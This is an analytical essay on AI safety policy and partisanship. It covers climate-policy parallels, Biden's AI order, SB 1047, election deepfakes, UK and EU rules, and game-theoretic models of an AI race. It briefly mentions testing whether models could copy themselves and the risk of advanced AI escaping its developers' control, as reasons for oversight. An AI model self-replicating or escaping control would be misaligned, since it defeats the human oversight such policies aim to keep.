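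The explanations have different implications for AI policy. If Heninger is right, AI safety groups can do a lot by finding Republican allies early. Merkley and Stecula's results suggest that prominent Democrats could hurt a safety bill among Republican voters just by championing it. If the reviewer is right about interests, the parties will divide over any rule that costs a powerful industry enough, whoever proposes it.

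### What division did to policy

The 2009 climate bill, known as Waxman–Markey, would have set a national limit on emissions and let companies trade permits under it. It failed for more than one reason. Democrats held the presidency and both chambers of Congress, but more than one in six House Democrats voted against the bill, and it needed some Republican votes to pass the House. It died in the Senate in 2010. According to Egan and Mullin, the Senate negotiations were as much about satisfying skeptical Democrats as about overcoming Republican resistance.

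Presidents then acted on their own, and their successors undid the work. Obama limited carbon pollution from power plants, Trump overturned many of Obama's policies, and Joe Biden began reversing Trump's on his first day in office. Since returning to power, Trump has again withdrawn the United States from international climate agreements and weakened limits on power plants. Some Republican-led states also repealed clean-energy policies that they had adopted in the 1990s and 2000s, often with Republican support.

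Democrats had become more united by 2022, when they passed the Inflation Reduction Act, which offered large tax credits for clean energy. Most bills need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, but Democrats used budget reconciliation, a procedure that lets a simple majority pass tax and spending measures. Because the Senate was split 50–50, they needed every Democratic senator, including Joe Manchin of West Virginia, who won concessions that environmental justice groups opposed. Egan and Mullin called the act the most consequential federal climate law to date.

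Less than three years later, Republicans controlled Congress and the presidency, and they used the same procedure to pass the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. Cama (2026) reports in *Greens look to midterms with congressional scorecard* that this July 2025 tax law rolled back the clean energy credits. The League of Conservation Voters, a campaign group, says Congress "gutted" the 2022 law's climate provisions, but some credits survived, including those for nuclear power and carbon capture.

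Local economic interests did not protect the rest. Egan and Mullin pointed out in 2023 that Iowa, Kansas, Oklahoma and Texas, all solidly Republican, had 38% of the country's clean-power capacity. They expected Republicans to face growing pressure to weigh those jobs and investments against the party's position. In 2025, most congressional Republicans still voted with their party.

The 1990 clean-air amendments, by contrast, are still law after 36 years. Support from both parties may have helped them last, but the two laws also differ in kind. The 2022 law's tax credits cost the government money every year, which makes them an obvious target when Congress wants to pay for tax cuts, and a simple majority can repeal them. Repealing a regulatory law like the 1990 amendments normally takes 60 votes in the Senate. Being easier to repeal may have shortened the 2022 law's life as much as the party-line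 vote did.

Most AI safety rules would be hard to pass the same way. Reconciliation is for taxes and spending, and a duty to test models or report incidents has little to do with the federal budget. A party could use reconciliation to fund a government testing institute, but the next majority could use it to cut that funding. To pass most safety rules, a party would need 60 senators of its own, some votes from the other party, or an end to the filibuster.

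Defenders of the Inflation Reduction Act can reply that the alternative was no law at all. By 2022, a large climate bill had no realistic prospect of Republican support. Three years of tax credits helped pay for wind farms, solar plants and factories that will keep running whatever Congress repeals. Egan and Mullin add that unity made Democrats more willing to use political capital on climate and gave them more to lose by defecting. For a party that holds power only briefly, passing a law that is vulnerable to repeal may still be worthwhile.

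A mobilized party also kept climate change on the political agenda. As of fall 2025, 65% of liberal Democrats called global warming a very important issue for their vote, up 12 points since 2014, according to EnviroNews Nigeria's *Global warming a vital issue in voting decisions*. Among conservative Republicans, the share fell 4 points, to 4%. The issue gained committed supporters in one party, but the national share rose only 3 points, to 35%. Republican opinion also varies by age. Kennedy and Pula found that 48% of Republicans under 30 wanted the government to do more about climate change, compared with 21% of those aged 50 and over.

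### How far the comparison with AI holds

A few companies build the most capable AI models, and like oil companies they have money to spend on politics. But limits on carbon threaten to reduce sales of coal and oil, while requiring audits or incident reports only adds to the cost of selling AI. Those requirements are more like the rules on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, which manufacturers could replace with substitutes. The Senate unanimously approved a treaty on those chemicals in 1988. The climate comparison looks much stronger for a long pause in training new models, because a pause would threaten AI companies' main business.

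AI companies haven't aligned with one party, and the pro-AI network Leading the Future backed candidates of both. That may not last, since oil and gas producers still gave more than a third of their contributions to Democrats in 1990.

The comparison is weaker on regional jobs. No Republican state depends on building frontier models the way West Virginia depended on coal. Several leading American developers are based in San Francisco, so local interests should, if anything, make some California Democrats protective of the industry. Data centers bring investment to Republican areas, but they employ few people once running, and many of their neighbors oppose them.

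Experts disagree about AI much more than about climate. Almost all climate scientists say that people are causing most of the warming, and opponents of climate policy had to rely on a few contrarians to dispute this. Prominent AI researchers disagree about how likely a catastrophe is, so each party could find serious experts to support its position. But agreement among scientists didn't protect climate policy. The share of Americans who thought most scientists believed in global warming rose from 48% in 1997 to 65% in 2008, then fell to 52% by 2010, according to Dunlap and colleagues.

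People could see the smog over Los Angeles and the fire on Ohio's Cuyahoga River before Congress passed the environmental laws of the 1970s. Climate change was harder to see, and linking a particular storm to it is still hard. AI poses both kinds of harm. Deepfakes are already visible, but until a disaster happens, the case for rules to prevent losing control of an advanced system has to rely on warnings, as the case for climate policy long did.

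AI's visible harms might also draw it into the older partisan divide over the environment. In a Gallup poll reported by UPI (2026), 46% of Americans worried a great deal about the environmental impact of AI data centers, slightly more than the 44% who worried as much about climate change. A majority of Democrats were very worried about data centers' impact, compared with no more than 38% of Republicans. If voters come to think of AI as an environmental issue, they could split along party lines even over a bill on testing models.

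Climate policy also suggests that politicians can address some of a problem's effects despite partisan division. Egan and Mullin note that Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, committed billions to wetland restoration and flood protection while avoiding mention of climate change and blocking efforts to cut emissions. Politicians who dislike the phrase "AI safety" could similarly pay to protect hospitals and power grids from AI-assisted cyberattacks. Like flood barriers, these defenses would help limit the damage, but they would not change how companies develop AI.

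AI is moving much faster than environmental politics did. The parties in Congress took almost half a century to go from a 15-point gap on environmental votes to a 92-point gap. ChatGPT came out four years ago, so AI's partisan phase may have hardly begun. But environmentalism emerged when the parties were unusually close together, while AI has arrived when voters are used to taking sides, so the parties could divide over AI in far less time.

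How quickly a risk develops also affects how useful a short-lived law is. Carbon dioxide accumulates over decades, so a later government can make up for some of what an earlier one failed to do. A later government may not be able to make up for a gap in AI safety rules if a dangerous system appears during that gap. Yet if the most dangerous period is short, even a law that lasts three years could cover much of it.

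Foreign competition affected climate policy too. The Senate opposed a treaty like Kyoto partly because it would bind the United States but not China or India. But competition can also help win support for a climate measure. Republican senators have proposed a Foreign Pollution Fee Act, which would put pressure on China by charging importers according to the carbon pollution from making their goods. George Mason University Center for Climate Change Communication's *Climate Change in the American Mind* found that 78% of registered voters supported the bill after reading a short description. Almost nobody had heard of it beforehand, and the description named no opponents, so support would probably fall in a real campaign.

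### Child safety and TikTok

Avoiding party division doesn't guarantee a law. Both parties want to protect children online, yet the main federal law on children's online privacy dates from 1998. In 2022, the Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal and the Republican senator Marsha Blackburn introduced the Kids Online Safety Act, which would require platforms to take reasonable care to prevent certain harms to minors. The Senate passed it by 91 votes to 3 in July 2024. The House never voted on it, and the bill lapsed at the end of that Congress. Technology companies had lobbied against it, and civil liberties groups feared that platforms would remove lawful speech to avoid liability.

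Congress acted faster on a narrower measure. The Take It Down Act requires platforms to remove intimate images posted without the subject's consent, including deepfakes. The House passed it 409 to 2, and Trump signed it in May 2025, less than a year after senators first introduced it. The Act addresses a specific harm with a specific remedy, whereas a bill requiring AI developers to take "reasonable care" against catastrophe would have more in common with the Kids Online Safety Act.

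The TikTok law passed even faster. In March 2024, House members introduced a bill to ban the app unless ByteDance, its Chinese owner, sold its American business. The House passed it eight days later by 352 votes to 65. Congress then put a revised version into a foreign aid package, which Biden signed in April, seven weeks after the bill was introduced. Supporters argued that China's government could use the app to collect Americans' data and influence their opinions.

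Rivalry with China helped that bill because the company it restricted was Chinese. Most AI safety rules would restrict American companies, so opponents of the rules can cite the same rivalry as a reason to leave those companies alone. Support from both parties also didn't ensure that the TikTok law was enforced. Trump had tried to ban the app in 2020 but later changed his mind, and he repeatedly postponed enforcement after returning to office in January 2025. An AI safety law enforced by a federal agency would be just as vulnerable to a president who disliked it.

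## AI in the 2024 elections

In 2024, politicians and journalists discussed AI mostly as a threat to elections and seldom as an issue for voters to decide. Many of them expected deepfakes to mislead voters on a huge scale, but that did not happen. Meanwhile, American party leaders and donors began to take sides on AI policy. Their first dispute was over an executive order, which one president can issue and the next can cancel without Congress's approval.

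### The Biden order and the party platforms

President Biden signed the order on October 30, 2023. Its main safety provisions relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that gives the president emergency powers over industry. The text in the Federal Register (2023) told the Secretary of Commerce to make developers of the largest models report to the government on:

- the training they were doing or planning, and how they protected it from sophisticated attackers;
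- who held the model's weights, the numbers that anyone needs to run a copy of it, and how they kept those weights secure;
- the results of red-team tests, in which people deliberately try to make a model do harm, including tests of whether it could help make biological weapons, exploit software flaws or copy itself.

These duties applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, more than any model was known to have used at the time. The threshold was 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological data. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report them too. The order also required the Energy Department to build tools for testing whether models could help create nuclear, biological or chemical threats. But companies did not need permission to train or release a model.

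In its platform, the Republican Party (2024) pledged to "repeal Joe Biden's dangerous Executive Order that hinders AI Innovation". It also accused Biden of imposing "Radical Leftwing ideas" on the technology, and promised AI development "rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing" instead. The repeal pledge came just after one to end the "Crypto crackdown". None of the platform's 20 headline promises was about AI.

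The complaint about left-wing ideas fits the order's sections on discrimination and civil rights much better than it fits the reports on biological weapons. But Republicans promised to repeal the whole order, so the safety reports would go too, without anyone having to argue against them. Trump kept the promise on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, according to the Congressional Research Service.

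Democrats devoted seven paragraphs of their 92-page platform to AI. They promised to invest in the AI Safety Institute, a government body that develops ways to test models, and to ban AI voice impersonations. They also promised to fight discrimination by algorithms and give workers a say in how employers use AI (Miller and Iyer, *US Election*, 2024). The party finished the platform in July, before Biden withdrew and Harris replaced him.

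The Democrats' plans for dangerous models relied on voluntary guidelines. The Center for AI Policy's *Democratic Platform Nails AI Strategy But Flubs AI Tactics* (2024) objected that, apart from the ban on voice impersonations, almost nothing in the platform's AI paragraphs had an enforcement mechanism. The center was lobbying for binding rules, but its reading was fair. The parties disagreed about whether to keep Biden's order, and neither proposed a law requiring developers to test frontier models.

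Democratic and Republican voters were about as far apart on AI regulation in 2024 as they were in 2026. Miller and Iyer reported a July 2024 poll of 1,161 voters in which 72% of Democrats and 52% of Republicans wanted more regulation of AI. That 20-point gap falls within the range of 13 to 24 points in 2026 polls. The pollsters and questions differed, but the comparison offers little evidence that two years of more intense debate drove voters further apart.

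### What the candidates said

At a rally in Iowa in December 2023, Trump promised to cancel Biden's executive order on AI and to ban the use of AI "to censor the speech of American citizens", according to The Washington Times (2024). He said little else about AI policy during the campaign. Fortune (2024) reported that he mentioned AI only once in his 92-minute convention speech, when he said it would require twice the electricity then available in the country. He had told a group of venture capitalists the same thing on a podcast in June.

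Harris had said more about AI, mostly as vice president. In November 2023, she went to London for a British summit about the potential catastrophes of advanced AI. In a speech there, she asked whether it was not "existential" for an older person to lose a health plan because of a faulty algorithm, or for a woman to be threatened with explicit deepfakes by an abusive partner. She acknowledged the need to consider threats to humanity's survival, but wanted governments to address "the full spectrum of AI risk".

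This approach brought together people worried about discrimination and people worried about catastrophe. It also made it easier for opponents to treat both concerns as a single left-wing program, as Republicans did in their platform.

Vance, then a senator, made a different argument at a Senate hearing in July, days before Trump chose him as running mate. He accepted that some uses of AI were harmful, but feared that concern about them would lead to premature rules that would "entrench the tech incumbents". This was an argument against big technology companies as well as regulation, so it could appeal to Republicans who distrusted Silicon Valley.

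The disagreement was still mostly rhetorical. Aaron Cooper of BSA, a software trade group, told Fortune there was "a lot of similarity" between the Trump and Biden administrations' approaches to AI. Trump had signed the first executive order on AI in 2019 and another on "trustworthy" AI in government late in his term, and Biden kept those policies. Fortune also reported that AI was not yet a top concern for voters, so neither candidate had much reason to go into detail.

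### Why some investors backed Trump

Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz run Andreessen Horowitz, one of the largest venture capital firms. They endorsed Trump on a podcast in July 2024. Less than two weeks earlier, in *The Little Tech Agenda*, they had called bad government policies "the #1 threat" to technology startups and said their firm would take part in politics only on issues that affected those startups (Andreessen and Horowitz, 2024).

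AI was one of the three main reasons Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz endorsed Trump. Another was a Biden proposal to tax unrealized capital gains at 25% for people worth over $100 million, which Andreessen called "the final straw", according to Hetzner (2024), in *Andreessen Horowitz founders endorse Trump*. He argued that startup founders who were rich only on paper would have to keep selling shares to pay the tax. The third reason was the government's treatment of cryptocurrency, in which their firm had invested heavily. According to Axios' *Crypto VCs split on the election* (2024), they took this grievance most personally. Crypto companies also spent heavily on the 2024 elections.

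On AI, they argued that Biden's order would protect the largest companies from competition. Andreessen warned of an "OPEC of AI", a reference to the cartel of oil-exporting countries. He also recounted a conversation in which White House officials said the government had classified whole areas of physics in the nuclear era and could do the same to the mathematics behind AI. He objected to holding back American companies with "onerous regulations" while China moved ahead.

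The text of the order doesn't support the strongest of these claims. It didn't restrict any field of mathematics, and it required reports, not licenses, from developers of models far larger than most startups could afford to build. The investors were more plausibly worried about later regulation, because a government that collects reports on the largest models is better placed to regulate them and could lower the reporting threshold. But that objection applies to almost any first step toward regulation.

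Despite the endorsement, technology investors were split between the candidates. Hetzner named Peter Thiel, David Sacks and Chamath Palihapitiya among the other technology investors backing Trump, and Elon Musk endorsed him too. But other investors organized as "VCs for Kamala", and by October Fortune had reported that Horowitz would also donate to Harris's campaign. The investors who backed Trump had several reasons, so their endorsements don't show how much AI policy mattered to them. The endorsements did give Trump allies who cared about AI policy, including Sacks, who later became his AI adviser.

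### California's SB 1047

The most important American fight over AI safety in 2024 took place in California. State senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced SB 1047 in February. According to CalMatters (2024), the bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and existing models that a company had spent more than $10 million to modify. Wiener wanted to prevent "critical harms", such as attacks on infrastructure or the creation of mass-casualty weapons.

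The final version, as summarized in CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024), would have made developers:

- be able to shut a model down completely, and write a safety and security protocol, before starting to train it;
- keep a model off the market if it posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling critical harm;
- hire an outside auditor every year from 2026;
- report safety incidents to the state attorney general;
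- let employees report dangers to the authorities without punishment.

Companies that rented out large amounts of computing power would have had to check whether a customer intended to train a covered model. A new Board of Frontier Models would have approved updates to the definition of a covered model. The state would also have planned a public computing cluster, CalCompute, for researchers and startups. The law firm Pillsbury described penalties of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, and 30% for later violations.

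Wiener softened the bill during the summer. He dropped a proposed state agency that would have reviewed developers' safety certifications, and developers no longer had to make those certifications under penalty of perjury. But he also made annual audits start earlier, in 2026 instead of 2028. Even after the changes, SB 1047 was much stricter than Biden's order, which required developers to report test results but let them release a model regardless of the results.

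Supporters and opponents of the bill did not divide neatly by party, as the table shows.

| Group | For the bill | Against the bill |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | Wiener and most Democratic state legislators | Nancy Pelosi, eight other California members of the US House, and Governor Gavin Newsom |
| Republicans | Assembly members Devon Mathis and Marie Waldron | Most Republican state legislators who voted in August |
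| Trump supporters in technology | Elon Musk | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz's firm |
| AI companies | Anthropic, with reservations | OpenAI, Meta and Google |
| AI researchers | Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio | Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun |

Musk, who had endorsed Trump in July, supported California's AI regulation bill in August, while Pelosi, the former Democratic speaker of the House, criticized its potential effect on innovation, according to JURIST's *California governor vetoes AI regulation bill for over-breadth* (2024). She called the bill "ill-informed", according to KQED's *Pelosi Blasts California AI Bill Heading to Newsom's Desk as 'Ill-Informed'*. Mathis, a Republican, argued in the Assembly that it was time for Big Tech to play by "some kind of a rule, not a lot, but something", according to ABC News' *California advances landmark legislation to regulate large AI models*.

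The companies disagreed about the bill. A Meta executive wrote that it would make AI "less safe" and endanger the open-source models that startups rely on, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. Anyone can download and alter an open-source model, so its developer can't shut down every copy or control how people use it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Newsom that after the amendments the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs".

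The votes on Senator Scott Wiener's AI bill were more partisan than his office suggested when it described the final Senate vote as bipartisan (*Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*). FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) lists 48 Assembly members in favor, of whom only Mathis and Waldron were Republicans. The other 15 Assembly Republicans voted no or did not vote. The Senate passed the bill 32 to 1 in May and 30 to 9 in August. It had nine Republican members in August, so the final vote may well have divided by party.

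Republicans may have turned against SB 1047 during the summer it became famous. That shift would fit the party-cue prediction, though the bill's text also changed between the votes and the industry was lobbying hard. It would fit Culpepper's quiet-politics prediction less well, since business opposition grew as the bill attracted attention. But Culpepper's argument requires voters to be paying attention, and most of the attention came from companies, researchers and politicians. Few Californians were likely to choose a legislator based on SB 1047.

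Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he gave two main objections. He argued that the bill could give the public "a false sense of security" by covering only the largest models, because smaller, more specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system, regardless of how people used it.

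The two objections are compatible, but they call for different laws. A law that addressed the first would cover smaller models and more companies, including some of the startups the $100 million threshold was meant to spare. Addressing the second would mean regulating uses such as medical or hiring decisions, which would do little to stop a model from helping someone build a weapon. The strongest reply to Newsom is that training cost is a crude but practical way to find models with new abilities before anyone knows what those abilities are.

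Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and said a California-only approach might be justified if Congress did nothing. But he opened his veto message by noting that the state was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. Gluck (2024), in *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*, described "staunch resistance" to the bill from many in Silicon Valley, including OpenAI.

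California's governor, Gavin Newsom, a Democrat, vetoed SB 1047, a Democratic bill that most Democratic legislators supported. Democrats had the votes to pass it without any Republican support. Safety bills in Congress need votes from both parties, so a partisan split can block them. The decisive disagreement over SB 1047 was among Democrats, about an industry based in their own state, so ending partisan conflict over AI would not have saved the bill. The disagreement also left room for compromise, and Newsom signed a narrower frontier-model law the following year.

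### Deepfakes

Two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024, voters received a robocall that imitated Biden's voice and discouraged them from voting. A New Orleans street magician had made the recording in 20 minutes for $1, according to PolitiFact. The political consultant who hired him faced 13 felony charges and a $6 million fine from the Federal Communications Commission. In February, the commission declared that existing limits on robocalls covered AI-generated voices. A New Hampshire jury acquitted the consultant in June 2025.

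PolitiFact noted that the call stood out partly because nobody repeated it. Two of the most damaging false stories of the autumn, about immigrants eating pets and about the government's response to hurricanes, spread largely without AI.

In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined every case in *Wired* magazine's database of AI use in elections around the world. They found no intent to deceive in 39 of the 78 cases. For example, a California candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis openly used a cloned version of it to speak to voters, and Venezuelan journalists used AI-generated presenters to protect themselves from the government.

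Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that making something similar without AI would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars in each of the 39 deceptive cases. For example, a voice impersonator could have recorded the fake Biden call. They also cited a News Literacy Project count in which "cheap fakes", such as slowed-down or misleadingly cut videos, were seven times as common as AI-generated content in the American election.

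The two researchers conclude that the hard part of spreading political lies is getting people to see and believe them, and that AI had done little to make this easier. People mostly accept false stories that fit what they already think, so better fakes might change few votes. However, the study did not measure whether anyone changed their vote. The database also includes only cases that somebody noticed and reported, so it would miss the most convincing fakes. The researchers had already predicted that AI would not cause a flood of misinformation, which gave them some stake in the answer.

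*Generative Propaganda* (2025) offers another explanation for why deceptive deepfakes were rare. Influencers and political consultants mostly used AI in ways that were obvious or that promoted their own side, because hidden attacks could bring lawsuits or damage their reputations. If that is right, the threat of punishment helped deter deceptive deepfakes, and their rarity in 2024 is not evidence that laws against them were unnecessary.

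About 20 states had laws on election deepfakes by election day, including Republican states such as Texas and Florida. Most required a label or banned deceptive fakes shortly before an election. The immediate trigger for California's laws was a parody video by Christopher Kohls that used a clone of Harris's voice and that Musk shared in July. Newsom said such manipulation should be illegal, and in September he signed three bills on AI and election content.

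Kohls sued, and a federal judge struck down two of the three laws. The first banned distributing deceptive election content. The judge suspended most of it in October 2024 and struck it down in 2025 as a violation of free speech. The second required large platforms to remove or label such content, and the judge struck it down because federal law generally protects platforms from responsibility for what their users post. The third, which requires political committees to disclose AI in their advertisements, was not part of the case. In January 2025, a federal judge in Minnesota refused to suspend that state's similar ban on deceptive election content, but mainly because of who the plaintiffs were and how long they had waited.

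Bipartisan support made these laws easy to pass but could not protect them from First Amendment challenges. Most AI safety rules are less vulnerable, since requiring developers to test a model for dangerous capabilities does not restrict political speech. Rules that require developers to publish information could still face free-speech challenges.

### Whether deepfakes displaced safety

Politicians have limited time for AI, so attention to deepfakes could have reduced attention to frontier models. Newsom's veto message is some evidence for this. He contrasted SB 1047 with bills on "current, rapidly evolving risks", including deepfakes, and said he had signed over a dozen bills on "specific, known risks" in the previous 30 days. Signing those bills allowed him to veto the safety bill without seeming indifferent to AI.

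California's legislators still dealt with both deepfakes and AI safety. According to Pillsbury, they sent Newsom 38 AI bills in the 2024 session, including SB 1047. Newsom's objections to SB 1047 were about how it chose which models to cover, and did not depend on deepfakes. The deepfake bills probably made his veto easier to defend, but there is little evidence that they caused it.

Worry about deepfakes may have increased support for regulating AI in general. *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke, 2025) reports three preregistered studies with more than 7,600 Americans, conducted between April and June 2024. In one experiment with 1,985 people, some learned about deceptive uses of AI in campaigns, others learned about its use in voter outreach or in running a campaign, and a control group received no information. Learning about deceptive uses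 increased support for strict AI regulation, including a ban on AI development.

Another experiment, by Jungherr and colleagues, tested whether voters punish a party for using AI to deceive. Its 4,451 respondents were split almost equally among Democrats, Republicans and independents. Some learned that Democrats had used AI deceptively, some learned that Republicans had, and the rest were told neither. The accused party's favorability did not fall significantly, even among its opponents. Respondents blamed the technology more than the politicians who misused it.

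Campaigns have little to lose by deceiving people with AI, and the public reaction could help supporters of AI safety rules. But the study measured opinions immediately after people read about the deception, and the effect may not have lasted. A person who wants to ban AI development after reading about a fake video also may not have thought about audits or incident reports. Public anger at deepfakes can create a general demand for action, which a legislature can satisfy with a law on deepfakes alone.

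### Britain

Labour's manifesto for the British election of July 4, 2024 promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models" and, in the same sentence, a ban on creating sexually explicit deepfakes. This was a more definite commitment to AI safety policy than anything in the Democratic or Republican platform in the United States.

AI was not a major campaign issue in Britain's 2024 general election. The Conservative government had hosted the 2023 summit at which Kamala Harris spoke and had set up the world's first AI safety institute, but it preferred voluntary agreements with developers. The Conservatives promised in their manifesto to spend more than £1.5 billion on large computing clusters, partly to support research on safe AI. The Liberal Democrats wanted a regulatory framework covering all sectors. The parties differed over how binding the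 rules should be, but none campaigned against AI safety.

Labour won a large majority, so the opposition could not block a bill. Two weeks later, in the King's Speech, which sets out the government's planned laws, ministers said they would "seek to establish" legislation for the most powerful models, but they did not list a bill. In November 2024, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said he would make developers' voluntary commitments legally binding within a year. The Guardian then reported a series of delays, first because ministers wanted to align with the new Trump administration, and later because they wanted a broader bill that also covered copyright.

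At the end of 2025, a year and a half after the election, the government had still not published the bill. Parliament had by then enacted the other half of the pledge through the Data (Use and Access) Act, which became law in June 2025 and made it a crime to create sexually explicit deepfakes of adults without their consent.

Labour made both promises to the same voters and had the same parliamentary majority to pass them. But deepfakes had identifiable victims, and the ban had almost no organized opponents. Binding rules for frontier models would affect a few powerful companies, most of them American, and few voters would notice if the government did not pass them. Labour's experience suggests that a manifesto pledge on AI safety means little unless somebody makes the government face political consequences for breaking it, even where the issue is not partisan.

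### The European Union

The European Union approved the AI Act before the European elections of June 6 to 9, 2024. The European Parliament passed it on March 13 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions, and member governments gave final approval in May. From August 2025, the Act would require developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess serious risks, report serious incidents and protect their models from theft.

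The hardest argument over those duties had been between governments rather than parties, and most voters heard little about it. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy proposed that developers of general-purpose models regulate themselves through codes of conduct, partly to protect European companies trying to catch up with American ones. The Parliament insisted on binding rules, and the two sides compromised in December.

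With the law already passed, AI was a minor subject in the European parties' manifestos, and the parties differed on it along familiar lines. The center-right European People's Party emphasized investment and Europe's ability to compete. The Party of European Socialists put more weight on workers' rights in a digital economy, and the Greens on surveillance and fundamental rights. The liberals supported innovation and were also concerned to protect individual freedoms. The European People's Party remained the largest group in the Parliament after the election.

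## The argument that the country must win an AI race

When Marc Andreessen endorsed Trump in 2024, he objected that American rules would hold companies back while China moved ahead. The Trump administration has since adopted that view, and Trump has declared that the country is "in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence" (Pew Research Center, *What Americans think about the global AI race*, 2026). AI companies make a similar case. In March 2025, OpenAI warned the US government that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030", and Google wrote that "policy decisions will determine the outcome" of a global competition. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) quotes both companies and calls the resulting policy the "Regulation Sacrifice", which rests on the belief that a country becomes more secure by giving up safety oversight to win the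 race.

Most American voters reject that bargain in polls, including many who want their country to lead. Racing can still be a rational choice for a country, depending on how dangerous it is, how much time it saves and how bad it would be to lose.

### What the frame leaves out

People who use the competitiveness frame judge AI policy by their country's position relative to a rival. By that measure, it doesn't matter if American and Chinese models both become more dangerous, because the gap between the two countries stays the same.

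In a race, delay looks like the main drawback of any rule. If an American company spends two months fixing a model that can help criminals break into banks, people focused on the race count the two months as a loss without crediting the break-ins the fix prevented. Safety then seems like something to trade for speed, although some safety work, such as protecting a model from theft, also helps protect the country's lead.

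The frame can also change who makes the decisions. Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, suggests that lawmakers may feel pressure to listen to the public about AI's ethical problems but rely on military and economic specialists, behind closed doors, when international competition is at stake. In tweets from 2017 to 2019, Schiff found that public attention predicted lawmakers' attention only when people discussed AI in general or its economic promise, not when they discussed ethics or competition. If commerce and defense officials take over AI policy, they may keep it out of public view, where Culpepper expects business to do best, even once voters care about it.

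### The case for racing

The best argument for racing takes the dangers of AI seriously. If advanced AI could give one country a decisive military advantage, or could escape its developers' control, it matters a great deal who builds it first. If American developers slow down and Chinese developers don't, the first dangerous system will come from a company that American regulators can't inspect. People who fear losing control of AI have as much reason to worry about that as military planners do.

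A lead also gives a developer time for testing. A developer that is two years ahead can test for a year and still finish first, whereas one that is two weeks ahead can hardly pause. On this view, the United States should build a lead now so that it can slow down later, when the systems are most dangerous.

For this to work, the rival has to be less careful. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, describe China's approach as combining rapid innovation with state-led risk management, so it is not obvious that China is careless. The lead also has to last. Abiri reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. A lead that shrinks that fast may leave time to test a model, but probably not to solve a hard research problem.

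Finally, the leading country has to be willing to use its lead for safety. That may be the weakest point in the argument, because a government that has spent years telling voters that a delay would mean defeat will find it hard to announce one.

### A two-country game

A simple game shows when racing makes sense. Countries A and B are trying to build a very powerful AI system, and each can be careful or race. Finishing first is worth 10 points, finishing second is worth 2, and a disaster is worth 0 to both. A careful country never causes a disaster, while a country that races and finishes first causes one with probability r. If only one country races, it always finishes first; otherwise, each has an even chance.

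If both countries are careful, each can expect (10 + 2) / 2 = 6 points. If both race, each can expect 6 × (1 − r). If only one races, it can expect 10 × (1 − r) and the careful country can expect 2 × (1 − r).

Here are the results when racing carries a 10% risk of disaster, with A's points first:

| | B is careful | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 6, 6 | 1.8, 9 |
| A races | 9, 1.8 | 5.4, 5.4 |

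If B is careful, A gets 9 points by racing and 6 by being careful. If B races, A gets 5.4 by racing and 1.8 by being careful. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both race and get 5.4 points each, although each would have got 6 if both had been careful. This is a prisoner's dilemma, where a promise to be careful is unreliable unless someone can enforce it, because each side gains by breaking it.

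Now raise the risk of disaster to 50%:

| | B is careful | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 6, 6 | 1, 5 |
| A races | 5, 1 | 3, 3 |

If B is careful, A now does better by being careful too, scoring 6 points instead of 5. But if B races, A should still race, because 3 is better than 1. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. Neither country wants to break a mutual promise to be careful, but each needs good evidence that the other is keeping it. Inspections could therefore be enough, whereas the first game would need penalties.

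Two facts decide which game the countries are playing: how likely racing is to cause a disaster, and how much a country loses by coming second. Racing against a careful rival pays if

r < (10 − L) / 20

where L is the value of seeing the rival win. With L at 2, the threshold is a 40% risk of disaster. Someone who thinks a Chinese victory would be as bad as a disaster sets L at 0, and the threshold rises to 50%. Someone who could live with it fairly comfortably might set L at 8, which lowers the threshold to 10%. Two people can therefore agree completely about the technical risk and still disagree about racing, because they disagree about China.

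A 40% risk is high, and many people who worry about AI would guess lower. With these payoffs, their lower estimates would imply the first game, where advocates of racing are right that one country can't safely be careful alone. But the advocates would still be wrong to conclude that the race is good for their country, which would do better under an agreement that both sides had to keep.

### Enmity and information

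Real developers can be more or less careful, and there are more than two of them. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman (2016) modeled this kind of race in *Racing to the Precipice*. Each team has a skill level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which is also the probability that its system will be safe. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety builds the first system. The model also includes enmity between teams, which runs from 0, when a team is as happy for a rival to succeed as to succeed itself, to 1, when it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

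If no team knows how skilled anyone is, including itself, all of them choose the same level of safety:

safety = μ / (n × e), up to a maximum of 1

Here n is the number of teams, e is enmity, and μ is how widely skill can vary. When μ is large, skill decides the race more than cutting corners does. With two teams, full enmity and μ at 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, which means a 50% chance of disaster. Halving enmity removes the risk. With four teams instead of two, still with full enmity, the risk rises to 75%.

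Talk of a race may therefore make the race more dangerous. A president who persuades developers that a rival's victory would be catastrophic increases enmity, which makes them willing to take more risk. The number of teams also matters, because American companies are racing each other too, and an agreement with China would not by itself end that competition.

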